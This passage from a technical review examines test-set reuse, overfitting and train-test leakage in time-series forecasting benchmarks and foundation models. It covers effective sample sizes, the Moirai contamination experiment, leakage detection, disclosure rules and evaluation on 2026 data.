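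The standard forecasting datasets have neither safeguard, since anyone can compute an exact test score at any time. But Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers are in effect using a Ladder if they respond only to clear improvements on the previous best. This could explain why heavily used benchmarks sometimes remain reliable.

The Ladder's protection is a weaker explanation for forecasting. A full results table has 72 scores, from nine datasets, four horizons and two error measures, and a paper can claim success for a new model that wins on only some of them. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this protection can disappear when a benchmark has many criteria. In the worst case, the necessary test-set size grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $\log k$, and this takes only a number of criteria proportional to $\log k$.

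Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks using limited feedback. When the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall average, the attacker's model ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard showed the task scores of every model that no earlier model had beaten on all tasks. These attacks were deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary research. The 72 forecasting scores are also closely related, so a model has far fewer than 72 separate ways to win.

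### How many test cases ETTh1 contains

All these results depend on $n$, the number of independent test cases, which is hard to define for a time series. ETTh1 has 2,880 test hours. At a horizon of 720 they yield 2,161 overlapping windows, but only four windows that don't overlap. The table gives the bound for $k = 200$ and $\delta = 0.05$ under both counts, supposing for the moment that each window's loss lies between 0 and 1:

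| Horizon | Overlapping windows | Bound if these were independent | Separate windows | Bound for separate windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 2,785 | 0.040 | 30 | 0.39 |
| 192 | 2,689 | 0.041 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 336 | 2,545 | 0.042 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 720 | 2,161 | 0.046 | 4 | 1.06 |

The bound of about 0.05 at horizon 720 treats windows as independent even when they share 719 of their 720 target hours. With four windows, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, because two numbers between 0 and 1 can never differ by more than 1. Reuse is only part of the problem, since four windows give a bound of 0.68 even for a single model fixed in advance.

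Overlap alone makes neighbouring scores nearly identical. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) gives $(W-h)/W$ as the exact correlation between averages of independent values over two windows of length $W$ that start $h$ steps apart. For neighbouring 720-hour windows, that is 719/720, or 0.9986. If the hourly errors were independent and didn't depend on when the forecast was made, the average over all 2,161 windows would be about as precise as an average over 3.4 independent ones. This is fewer than the four non-overlapping windows that fit in the test period because the hours are weighted unequally: the first and last hours each enter the average once, while the middle 1,442 each enter it 720 times.

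Counting the test set as only four cases understates the evidence, because each window's score averages over 720 hours and seven channels and so varies less than a single yes-or-no result would. But a model that misjudges the general level of demand will be wrong in the same direction for weeks, so 720 hours provide much less evidence than 720 independent tests. The effective number of cases depends on how long such mistakes last, and it can differ between models.

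Ignoring overlap between test windows produces false positives. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) measured the false-positive rate of a standard test at the 5% level in time-series classification. The rate was 5.4% when windows didn't overlap and 16.9% when they overlapped by 75%. For conclusions about new people, treating windows as independent gave a rate of 72.4%. Correcting for dependence within each recording session lowered it only to 66.2%, while giving each person equal weight lowered it to 5.5%.

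For a claim about electricity transformers in general, the sample size is the number of transformers, and the four ETT datasets come from only two. The 15-minute files have more test steps than the hourly ones (11,520 each, according to Nixtla's documentation), but they cover the same 120 days. If the data run without gaps from the start of July 2016, those days fall between late October 2017 and late February 2018, so all four ETT scores measure forecasts for the same two transformers during one winter.

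The other datasets aren't much longer. At a horizon of 720 steps, the test periods contain 14 non-overlapping windows for Weather, seven for Electricity, four for Traffic and two for Exchange. The hundreds of channels in Electricity and Traffic add information, but they aren't independent, since a public holiday affects most clients and roads at once.

### Squared errors and paired differences

The bound also assumes that losses can't exceed 1, but squared error has no upper limit. On standardised data, a miss of three standard deviations gives a squared error of 9. If every window's MSE were below some known ceiling $M$, researchers could divide the losses by $M$, apply the bound and multiply the result by $M$. With a ceiling of 10, the 0.046 in the table would become 0.46. But nothing guarantees a ceiling, as TimeMixer's enormous error on Exchange showed. Without one, a few windows with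 very large errors can determine the average.

Comparisons between models are less noisy than this suggests. The bound concerns each model's error separately, while a ranking depends only on the differences. If a cold spell raises every model's error by a similar amount, it hardly changes the gaps between them. When two models' window errors have the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, their difference has a standard deviation of

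$$s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With a correlation of 0.99, that is only 14% of $s$. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025), a paper on AI weather models, tests such paired differences and reduces the sample size to allow for the correlation between successive forecasts.

But the gaps in forecasting tables are often tiny too. Suppose the MSE has a standard deviation of 0.1 between independent windows, and any two versions of a model have a correlation of 0.99. Over four windows, the difference between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.007. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto question what has really improved when a model lowers the MSE by 0.003, and in this example a gap of that size could easily appear without any real improvement. Picking the best of five equally good versions would produce an apparent gain of about 0.006, and picking the best of 200 about 0.014. The standard deviation and correlation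 here are invented, but researchers could estimate the real values from the window-level errors that their code already computes.

### Evidence from image benchmarks and Kaggle

Image classification has had the same problem for longer, and the damage there seems small. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used intensively for almost a decade. They followed the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could, then tested a wide range of published models.

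Accuracy fell by 3–15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11–14 on ImageNet. To explain the drops, Recht and colleagues split the change in loss into three parts. If $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are a model's losses on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are its true losses on the two populations of images behind them, then

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'}).$$

The drop in accuracy from the old test images to the new ones can be split into adaptive overfitting, a difference in difficulty between the two sets of images, and chance variation in the new sample. The chance variation was too small to explain the drops.

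Separating the first two parts requires scores from a series of models. Later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier ones did, whereas they should have lost more if years of tuning had produced the gains. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. The order of the models hardly changed on either benchmark. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely explanation for the drops.

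*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder data by studying 120 classification competitions on Kaggle. Kaggle splits each test set in two, usually at random. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but the private part decides the winner. Overfitting to the public part should make public scores better than private ones. Even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions, the two scores typically differed by less than one percentage point of accuracy.

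The exceptions resemble forecasting datasets. One competition had about 4,000 test cases from only seven people, another had a public test set of 90 cases, and a third hadn't properly randomized its data split. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting from repeated use. They meant independent cases, so ETTh1's 2,161 overlapping windows fall far short.

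In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 image and language models to measure the effect of choosing hyperparameters by test accuracy. They selected the best of 30 random settings once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, choosing by test accuracy raised accuracy by at most 0.18 percentage points. In 48% of runs it gained nothing, nearly always because both methods chose the same settings. On MRPC, a much smaller language dataset, it gained 1.0–1.6 points. The ranking of models stayed the same except for swaps between close neighbours on two datasets.

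Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm to rankings if everyone does it. But someone proposing a new model may tune it on the test set while copying older scores for its rivals, which could have changed the ranking on MRPC. With validation tuning, the best model scored 86.23% and the runner-up 85.96%. With test tuning, the runner-up scored 87.13%, so it would have ranked first if its developers alone had done this. The researchers also acknowledge that one random search of 30 settings can't reproduce years of reuse by a whole community, and that they didn't test regression, the prediction of numbers, which includes forecasting.

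### Whether this carries over to forecasting

Some explanations for these reassuring results apply to forecasting better than others. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) attributes the lack of overfitting partly to the similarity of models. If 200 models make nearly the same mistakes, testing them all gives far fewer than 200 chances of a lucky score. This probably helps in forecasting too, since Brigato and colleagues found that very different designs reach similar errors after tuning. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting is harder when a classifier must choose among many classes, but this doesn't apply to forecasts, which have no classes. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) warn in *Are We Learning Yet?* that regression benchmarks may suffer more from reuse than classification benchmarks.

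The closest evidence from forecasting comes from competitions. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six Kaggle competitions, mostly about retail sales, and were surprised to see no substantial overfitting to validation data that entrants had reused. The 50th-placed entries still beat the better of two naive forecasts by at least 10% on the final hidden data. But these competitions lasted months, and most had hundreds or thousands of series, so they provide little evidence about a handful of test periods that a whole field has reused for five years.

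Brigato and colleagues report that the developers of BasicTS+, a benchmark of 28 forecasting models, also think researchers may have overfitted ETT, Electricity, Weather and Exchange. Brigato and colleagues' scores allow a rough check. If later models owed their gains to these familiar datasets, their advantage over an older model should shrink on other datasets. PatchTST, iTransformer and TimeXer beat the older DLinear in 13 of 21 comparisons on the seven standard datasets and in 10 of 21 on the seven others. Overfitting would produce a difference in this direction, but this one is far too small to show anything, and the two groups of datasets differ in many other ways.

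Nobody appears to have retested published models on new data for the nine long-horizon datasets, as Recht and colleagues did for images, so how far researchers have overfitted these datasets is unknown. For ETT, a first attempt could use existing data, because the standard split leaves unused the 3,020 hours of ETTh1 that come directly after the test period. Researchers could run the published models on those hours and see whether the later models keep their lead over the earlier ones. The hours contain 31 separate windows at a horizon of 96, but only four at a horizon of 720.

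## How test data leaks into pretrained models

When researchers reuse a test set for years, information about it reaches new models through their decisions. It can reach foundation models more directly, because their training data may include the test period. Splitting a dataset by date keeps the test values out of training if the model trains only on that dataset. But a foundation model trains on dozens or hundreds of datasets, and splitting the data in one collection doesn't remove a copy from another.

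*Direct leakage* occurs when the training data contain the test observations or copies of them. *Indirect leakage* occurs when the training data contain other series from the test period that are correlated with the test series, as German share prices were with American ones in the crash of early 2020. Both can lower a model's benchmark error without making it better at forecasting future values.

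### Which models trained on which datasets

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 foundation models that appeared at leading machine-learning venues up to January 2026. For each model, they recorded whether its developers had used each dataset only for pretraining, split it by date for training and testing, or kept it for zero-shot tests. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6%, or about 24, had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data.

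Only those two dozen datasets could support a zero-shot comparison of all 22 models. The test values of the other 94% have not necessarily leaked, because a dataset counts as used if just one model trained on it, even if that model's developers held back the test period. Researchers can still compare two models fairly on any dataset that neither has trained on, but the choice of datasets shrinks as they add models.

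Australian Electricity Demand, a dataset of five half-hourly series, has been used in conflicting ways. Lag-Llama and Timer used it for pretraining, Moirai split it for training and testing, and Chronos and TimesFM used it for zero-shot tests. Researchers often treat the ETT datasets as zero-shot tests too, but Lag-Llama included some of them in its pretraining data and UniTime trained on them. Meyer and colleagues also found that TimesFM seems to have used the same hourly traffic dataset for both pretraining and its reported evaluation.

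Independent evaluators have also tested models on data the models were pretrained on. According to Meyer and colleagues, a peer-reviewed comparison by Saravanan and others in 2024 tested foundation models on Electricity, a dataset that every model in the comparison had been pretrained on. In 2025 Montet and others used a Spanish energy dataset that was also in the tested models' pretraining data. Chronos had a symmetric percentage error of 4.9 on that dataset, against 8.1 for the best model that was not a foundation model. Leakage may explain part of that gap, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell how much.

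### How one solar dataset became several

These overlaps are hard to find because collections rename, resample and rescale their data. The Alabama Solar dataset of Lai and colleagues comes from a larger American dataset that other groups also used. Meyer and colleagues followed it through several collections:

| Collection | Area | Intervals | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos training data | All US states | 5 minutes, 1 hour | Pretraining Chronos |
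| Monash archive | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 week | Pretraining Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixers |
| GIFT-Eval | Alabama | 10 minutes, 1 hour, 1 day, 1 week | Testing foundation models |

Chronos took its data from the original provider, while GIFT-Eval took its data from Lai and colleagues. A search for shared file names or sources would therefore miss the connection. A search for identical numbers could miss it too, since a 10-minute total doesn't appear in a list of 5-minute readings.

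Developers who knew of the problem handled it in different ways. The TiRex and Toto developers left Solar out of their training data as a precaution, and TiRex's developers noted that it was hard to verify whether the versions were identical. Sundial's developers wrote that they had removed all overlaps with GIFT-Eval but didn't list them, so readers can't check whether Solar was included.

Other copies are harder to spot because their values have been rescaled. Elecdemand, a dataset in the Monash archive, is part of Australian Electricity Demand with every value divided by 1,000. Different datasets can also be mistaken for copies because they share a name. Two collections contain ride-hailing data from 2015 and cite the same source, but one holds Uber trips and the other Lyft trips. Meyer and colleagues conclude that researchers have to compare the actual values and allow for any changes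 that earlier users made.

### The Moirai experiment

The most direct evidence that exposure to test data lowers errors comes from *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name. The public versions of Moirai, which comes in three sizes, had been pretrained on LOTSA, a collection that included several datasets Aksu and colleagues wanted to use for testing. They removed these datasets, trained new "clean" Moirai models on the rest, and compared them with the originals.

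They measured the mean absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the actual value, and then divided the result by that of the seasonal naive forecast. A score of 0.5 therefore means half the baseline's error. The medium and long horizons are 10 and 15 times the short one. These are the scores for three transport datasets, with lower scores better:

| Dataset | Horizon | Small, exposed | Small, clean | Base, exposed | Base, clean | Large, exposed | Large, clean |
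|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle traffic, 5 minutes | Short | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| | Medium | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| | Long | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| M_DENSE, hourly | Short | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| | Medium | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 1.18 |
| | Long | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 1.69 |
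| SZ_TAXI, 15 minutes | Short | 0.95 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| | Medium | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| | Long | 2.12 | 2.30 | 2.16 | 2.42 | 2.14 | 2.24 |

On the Seattle data at the medium horizon, the exposed large model's error was 61% lower than the clean one's. But on the taxi data at the same horizon, the exposed models did worse than the clean ones at all three sizes, as they did on the daily version of M_DENSE.

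Meyer and colleagues report an advantage for the exposed models of 8, 15 and 29 percentage points at the short, medium and long horizons. These figures need correcting. The scores are ratios to a baseline, so the differences aren't percentage points. The averages cover only four of the nine combinations of dataset and interval, and they include an error from the original paper, where the medium and long scores for the hourly Seattle data duplicate the short and medium scores for hourly M_DENSE. The duplicated scores contradict the paper's full results, where the clean base model scores 0.86 on the hourly Seattle data at the medium horizon instead of 0.65.

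Without the copied scores, the exposed models' average advantage over all nine combinations is 0.03 at the short horizon. Over the three combinations in the table, it is 0.17 at the medium horizon and 0.30 at the long horizon. The large model's result on M_DENSE alone accounts for 44% of the long-horizon average.

Meyer and colleagues also conclude that larger models benefit much more from leakage. With the copied scores removed, the average advantage is still 0.04 for the small model, 0.08 for the base model and 0.21 for the large one. But the clean large model did unusually badly on M_DENSE at the two longer horizons, scoring 1.18 and 1.69, compared with 0.59 and 0.61 for the clean base model. Something may have gone wrong with that model on that dataset. Without those two horizons, the advantages are 0.03, 0.08 and 0.10, so the evidence that the large model benefits more than the base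 model is weak.

The original models were trained on whole datasets that were left out of the clean models' training data. These included the earlier history of the test series as well as any test values. Some of the original models' advantage could therefore come from familiarity with the domain rather than from leaked test values. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train a third set of models on everything except the test periods.

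Leakage can substantially lower a model's error without changing its rank. In the main GIFT-Eval comparison, Aksu and colleagues used leak-free versions of Moirai but had to test the public versions of Chronos and TimesFM, whose training data partly overlapped with the benchmark. The large Moirai still ranked ahead of both, with a mean rank of 6.0, against 8.3 for the best Chronos and 8.6 for TimesFM.

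### Leakage through correlated series

Removing every copy of a test dataset from the training data doesn't stop indirect leakage. Suppose a model is trained on the German DAX index up to the end of 2020 and then given the S&P 500 up to February 2020. This input looks much like the DAX in the same weeks, and the model has learned what the DAX did next. It can therefore forecast the crash without having trained on any S&P 500 data.

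Training data can leak information about a test set if it includes related series from the same period. Rodrigo and Ortiz demonstrated this in 2024 with public transport in Madrid, in an experiment that Meyer and colleagues describe. They withheld the number of metro passengers and trained two versions of a model on bus, road and train traffic. One version's training data stopped before the metro test period, and the other's continued to the end of it. The mean absolute error on the metro series was 43% lower for the second version, at 248 compared with 439.

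Madrid is close to the most favorable case for this kind of leakage, because nearly all the training series were strongly correlated with the test series. Leakage may not explain all of the 43%, though, because the second version also had more training data, and more data of the same kind might have helped even if they had come from an earlier year.

Meyer and colleagues ran a harder test, in which only a small share of the training data came from correlated series. They trained a small Transformer from scratch on each of two versions of a dataset of 484 series, seven of them stock indices and the rest unrelated daily and monthly data. The indices ended in December 2019 in the clean version and in December 2020 in the exposed version. Each version had about 205,900 values, and about 1,600 of those in the exposed version came from the test period. Both models then forecast the S&P 500 for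 2020, and neither had trained on that index.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. These are the mean absolute errors, averaged over the seeds:

| Period in 2020 | Clean | Exposed | Runs in which the exposed version did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 May | 216.9 | 190.2 | 8 of 10 |
| After 1 May | 108.3 | 108.7 | 6 of 10 |

The exposed version's error was 12% lower during the crash but no lower afterwards. This would be expected if it had learned the shape of the crash, since a generally better model should have had lower error afterwards too. The average gain over the ten seeds was 27 index points, about 2.6 times its standard error, so random variation in training is unlikely to explain it.

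But the seeds repeat only the training, so the test still covers one index in one crash. That crash hit every major market at once, which makes indirect leakage unusually easy. One of the seven training indices was the Dow Jones, which consists of large American companies that also belong to the S&P 500, so training on it comes close to direct leakage. Some of the gain could also come from different settings, because the researchers tuned the clean version on stock data from late 2019 and the exposed version on data from late 2020.

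Neither experiment shows how much indirect leakage affects a large foundation model. Meyer and colleagues expect large models to be more susceptible because they can memorise more and their training data are more likely to include something correlated with any given test series. That is plausible, but large models might also be less susceptible. To benefit, a model has to match its lookback window to the right moment in its training data, and among millions of series, many windows will look similar but continue differently. The researchers say the size of the effect in real models is largely unknown.

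A pretrained model could learn about a test period from a different but related dataset. Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto all include two Melbourne datasets in their data. One counts pedestrians and has a test period at the end of April 2020, and the other records the city's weather from 2010 to May 2021. A model that has learned the weather on the test days might forecast the number of pedestrians a little better. Meyer and colleagues present this only as a possibility and did not measure whether it changed any scores.

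Researchers also disagree about whether training on the same data recorded at a different interval counts as leakage. The TiRex and TimesFM teams treated different intervals as practically independent. Meyer and colleagues argue that they are dependent, since a daily total rises and falls with the hourly readings it sums. They classify such overlap as indirect leakage, but it can be nearly direct. A model trained on all of ETTm1, the 15-minute version of ETTh1, has in effect trained on the test period of ETTh1.

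### Recall in language models

Some forecasting models reuse a language model. LLMTime, for example, writes the past values as text and takes the language model's continuation as the forecast. The language model's training text may include the public file that contains the test values. It may also include news reports about the test period, which could reveal that share prices crashed in March 2020 even if the text contains no table of prices.

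Low error doesn't distinguish a model that forecasts an outcome well from one that recalls it. Language-model researchers met this problem earlier. Meyer and colleagues point out that models trained on large web crawls had already seen many of the tasks later used to test them. If a forecasting model started out as a language model, users checking for leakage would therefore need to know what its training text contained and when that text ended, as well as which time-series datasets it was trained on.

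### Detecting exposure from a model's behaviour

If the training data are unavailable or poorly documented, researchers can try to infer from the model whether it was trained on the test data. Low error is poor evidence, because a smooth series with a regular daily cycle is easy to forecast even for a model that was not trained on it. *TSFMAudit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes fine-tuning the model briefly on the suspect dataset and measuring how quickly its error falls and how far its parameters move. If the model has already been trained on the dataset, a small change in its parameters should reduce the error substantially.

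Let $\ell_0$ be the model's mean squared error before fine-tuning and $\ell_t$ its error after $t$ passes through the data. Let $w_t$ be the distance between the model's original parameters and its current ones. Leaving out the tiny constants that prevent division by zero, the relative improvement $d_t$ and the *adaptation efficiency* $a_t$ are

$$d_t=\frac{\ell_0-\ell_t}{\ell_0},\qquad a_t=\frac{d_t}{w_t}.$$

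If the error falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the relative improvement is 0.2. If the parameters moved a distance of 2, the efficiency is 0.1, and if they moved 4, it is 0.05. High efficiency suggests exposure, but an easy dataset can also produce it. Li and colleagues therefore run the same procedure on four reference methods with no time-series pretraining, such as a small network with random initial parameters. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of exposure from the differences and ratios between the suspect model's measurements and those of the references.

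The method reports exposure when a dataset's score exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues set this threshold at the highest score that any dataset labelled clean received during calibration. This makes false positives rare, but the method misses many exposed datasets.

They tested the method on six foundation models and 137 datasets. To summarise the results, they used the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing, and *balanced accuracy*, the average of the shares of exposed and clean datasets that the method classifies correctly. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Averaged over the six models, the results were:

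| Evidence used | Matthews coefficient | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Error before fine-tuning | 0.044 | 0.528 |
| Fall in error during fine-tuning | 0.055 | 0.522 |
| Fine-tuning measurements, no references | 0.032 | 0.539 |
| Fine-tuning measurements with all references | 0.125 | 0.603 |

The full method outperforms the alternatives but is only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues call the coefficients modest and attribute this to the strict threshold and unreliable labels.

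They also report a much higher coefficient, 0.498, when they pool the results for all six models. But the share of datasets labelled as exposed ranges from 9% for TimesFM 2.0 to 96% for the first Moirai, and those differences can raise a pooled score. A rule could ignore the datasets and label everything as exposed for Kairos and both versions of Moirai, and everything as clean for Chronos, TiRex and TimesFM 2.0. Over all 822 pairs of model and dataset, that rule would have a coefficient of 0.77. The average over separate models is therefore more informative.

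In a further test, Li and colleagues applied the method to the 50 datasets of *It's TIME*, which were assembled after all six models had been released. They treated every dataset as clean, and the method classified 292 of the 300 model-dataset pairs that way. This suggests that false alarms are rare on new data, but not that the method can find leakage, since a method that never reported any would have scored 300 out of 300. If the false alarm rate was also about 3% in the main test, a balanced accuracy of 0.603 would mean that the method found only about a quarter of the exposed datasets.

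Li and colleagues also checked whether the method could handle rescaled copies, and found that it worked about as well after they normalised the values of repeated datasets. However, the method already rescales every window by the mean and standard deviation of its past values, which cancels most changes of scale. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method handles copies averaged over longer intervals, as with Solar.

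The labels come from papers, model cards and other official documents. A dataset is labelled exposed if these documents list it as training data for the model, and clean if they don't mention it. These labels can be wrong. Li and colleagues label Solar as exposed for TiRex, for example, but Meyer and colleagues report that TiRex's developers deliberately excluded it. Even a perfect detector would appear to make mistakes when scored against wrong labels.

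### What developers disclose

Because detection is unreliable, benchmarks depend on developers to say what their models trained on. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, requires anyone who submits a pretrained model to state, for each task, whether the model trained on any part of the task's dataset. This includes the dataset's training period as well as its test period, because the benchmark is meant to test zero-shot forecasts.

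Developers of the models in fev-bench's main results had to report overlap between their training data and the benchmark's tasks. The overlap affected 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10% for TimesFM-2.5, 8% each for FlowState and Toto, 1% for TiRex and none for Chronos-2, which ranked first. Several of fev-bench's creators also developed Chronos-2, so they knew both the benchmark and the model's training data well.

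When a model's training data overlaps with a task, the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with the score of Chronos-Bolt, which has no reported overlap. Shchur and colleagues also considered dropping such tasks, either for the affected model or for every model. The first option would leave models with scores on different sets of tasks, and the second would shrink the benchmark with each new submission. They set aside Moirai-2.0, which overlapped on many tasks, and removed the ten tasks that overlapped for at least one other model. The ranking of the remaining models didn't change.

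Replacing scores in this way pulls a model's overall result towards Chronos-Bolt's. On probabilistic forecasts, Moirai-2.0's error was 39.3% below the seasonal naive forecast's and Chronos-Bolt's was 38.9% below, but the two models have identical scores on 28 of the 100 tasks because of the replacement. The rule is meant to discourage developers from training on the benchmark, and it does so if their model would otherwise beat Chronos-Bolt on the affected tasks. However, it also gives those developers a reason not to report an overlap, and reporting one would improve a weaker model's score.

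Shchur and colleagues say that self-reporting is the only practical option for a public benchmark at present. They point out that GIFT-Eval also depends on it, and that *It's TIME* will too once new models can train on its data. They also write that the necessary information is already public for every pretrained model with downloadable parameters. That seems too optimistic, since Sundial's developers didn't list the datasets they had excluded. Even honest developers can only report the overlaps they know about, and a developer who downloaded solar data for the whole United States may not realise that a benchmark contains the Alabama part under another name.

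Fev-bench's rule also leaves out some overlaps on purpose. Developers have to report a dataset only if they trained on it at the same interval. A model trained on the 5-minute solar data could therefore count as unexposed on the 10-minute version, although each 10-minute value comes from two 5-minute values. Developers also don't have to report correlated series from the test period, so a model with no reported overlap can still benefit from indirect leakage. If developers disclosed when their training data end, as well as which datasets they contain, users could at least see which test periods carry that risk.

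## Tests on data recorded after the models were trained

Researchers don't have to rely on developers' reports of overlap if they test a model on data recorded after it was trained. A model whose training data end in 2025 can't have seen Danish electricity demand for January 2026, so direct leakage is impossible. It can't have seen Swedish demand for that month either, which rules out indirect leakage through a correlated series.

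Many developers don't disclose when their training data end. Researchers can instead test a model on values recorded after its release, which can't have been in its training data. This safeguard is temporary, because developers can train later models on those values once they are public.

Testing on later data doesn't remove *domain familiarity*, the advantage a model gets from having trained on earlier data of the same kind. For example, views of a celebrity's Wikipedia page jump when the celebrity dies and then fall back. This pattern recurs from year to year, so a model trained on old page views has an advantage on new ones. That advantage is useful for forecasting page views, but a hospital can't expect the same benefit when it forecasts admissions.

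### Seven groups of series from 2026

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared 13 forecasting methods on 2,254 series, with every forecast starting on 1 January 2026. Four methods are classical, three are models that the researchers trained separately on each group of series, and six are pretrained foundation models. The table gives the lowest mean MASE of each kind:

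| Group | Series | Horizon | Classical | Trained on the group | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 14 days | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 13 weeks | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 8 months | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 48 hours | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 48 hours | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
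| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 48 hours | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 14 days | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

The researchers compared the methods by mean rank. Foundation models ranked first in five groups, but on electricity they ranked behind Theta, a classical method that won the M3 competition. Theta's lead wasn't statistically significant, so the result suggests that pretraining gave no advantage on electricity rather than that foundation models were worse. On exchange rates, the Friedman test detected no difference among the 13 methods.

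Pretraining explains less of the foundation models' advantage on weather and air quality than the comparison with classical methods suggests. On air quality, the best foundation model's error was 13% lower than the best classical method's but only 1% lower than that of N-BEATS, which the researchers trained only on the air-quality data. The corresponding figures for weather were 12% and 5%.

Each series was forecast only once, so the hourly groups cover just the first two days of January, one of them a public holiday with unusual electricity demand. The exchange rates are all against the euro, so a single movement of the euro during those two weeks would affect all 29. The comparison also did not include the plain naive forecast, the usual standard for exchange rates. Its seasonal naive forecast, which repeats values from seven steps earlier, is a weaker baseline.

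The study also checked 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the actual value 80% of the time. Averaged over the seven groups, Moirai 2's intervals contained the actual value 71% of the time, and Theta's did so 89% of the time. A company that used Moirai 2's intervals to decide how much stock to hold would run short more often than it planned.

### A model released after its test period

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi state that all six foundation models came out before 1 January 2026. This is wrong for TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August 2026. The test values run only to the end of August, so the release date does not show that any of them were recorded after this model was trained.

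According to Ebrahim and colleagues, Google's documentation lists TimesFM-3's training data as the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection, Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google Trends queries up to the end of 2022, and synthetic series. If the list is complete, the model didn't train on the test values. But this conclusion relies on the developer's own account, and the test was designed to make that unnecessary.

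Leaving TimesFM-3 out changes the results little. By the published ranks, TimesFM 2.5, released in September 2025, would take first place on daily and weekly page views, and Chronos-2 and Moirai 2 would tie for first on air quality. The count would still be five wins, one loss and one tie. The largest gain over a classical method, on weekly page views, would fall from 28% to 27%. But the error undermines the claim that the test's design rules out contamination for every model.

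### Domain familiarity on Wikipedia

The foundation models' largest gains were on page views, which make up most of TimesFM's training data (about 100 billion values at hourly, daily, weekly and monthly intervals). Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first tested whether two properties of the series explained the gains: the strength of the seasonal pattern and the *spectral entropy*, which is high when a series has no dominant rhythm. Neither did. Weekly page views and exchange rates had almost identical values on both measures, yet the foundation models gained 28% on page views and showed no detectable gain on exchange rates.

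They then ranked the six foundation models on every series. On page views, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on average. On all other series, the difference was only 0.09 places. The researchers argue that the difficulty of a series can't explain this, because both families forecast the same series.

The pattern also holds between TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2, which were released within about a month of each other. In the published ranks among all 13 methods, TimesFM 2.5 was 0.32 places ahead of Chronos-2 on page views and 0.39 places behind it on the other series. This comparison leaves out the late-released TimesFM-3 and the older Chronos-Bolt versions, which are two of the three Chronos models and could worsen that family's average.

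Sampling intervals are a more serious problem. None of the Wikipedia series is hourly, whereas 725 of the 754 other series are. TimesFM may therefore do better on the Wikipedia series because it is better at daily and weekly data, rather than because it trained on Wikipedia page views. Of the other series, only the 29 exchange-rate series could distinguish these explanations, and no method clearly beat another on them. Hourly page views would be a useful test, since TimesFM trained on those too.

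The monthly results also fit poorly, because TimesFM trained on monthly page views but Chronos-2 ranked 0.02 places ahead of TimesFM 2.5 on that group. Testing both families on the same series controls only for difficulty that affects both equally. If one design handles sudden bursts better, it will do well on page views whatever its training data contained.

Most of the gain over Theta isn't specific to TimesFM. On weekly page views, TimesFM-3's error was 28% below Theta's, and Chronos-2's was 26% below. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi didn't examine what the Chronos models had trained on. If that data included page views, familiarity could explain much of the gain for both families, but comparing the two would give little indication of how much. The researchers call the finding an association and describe its size as modest. A firmer test would need several kinds of data, each familiar to some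 models and new to others, and developers would have to disclose enough about their training data for researchers to tell which models had seen each kind.

### Simulated series

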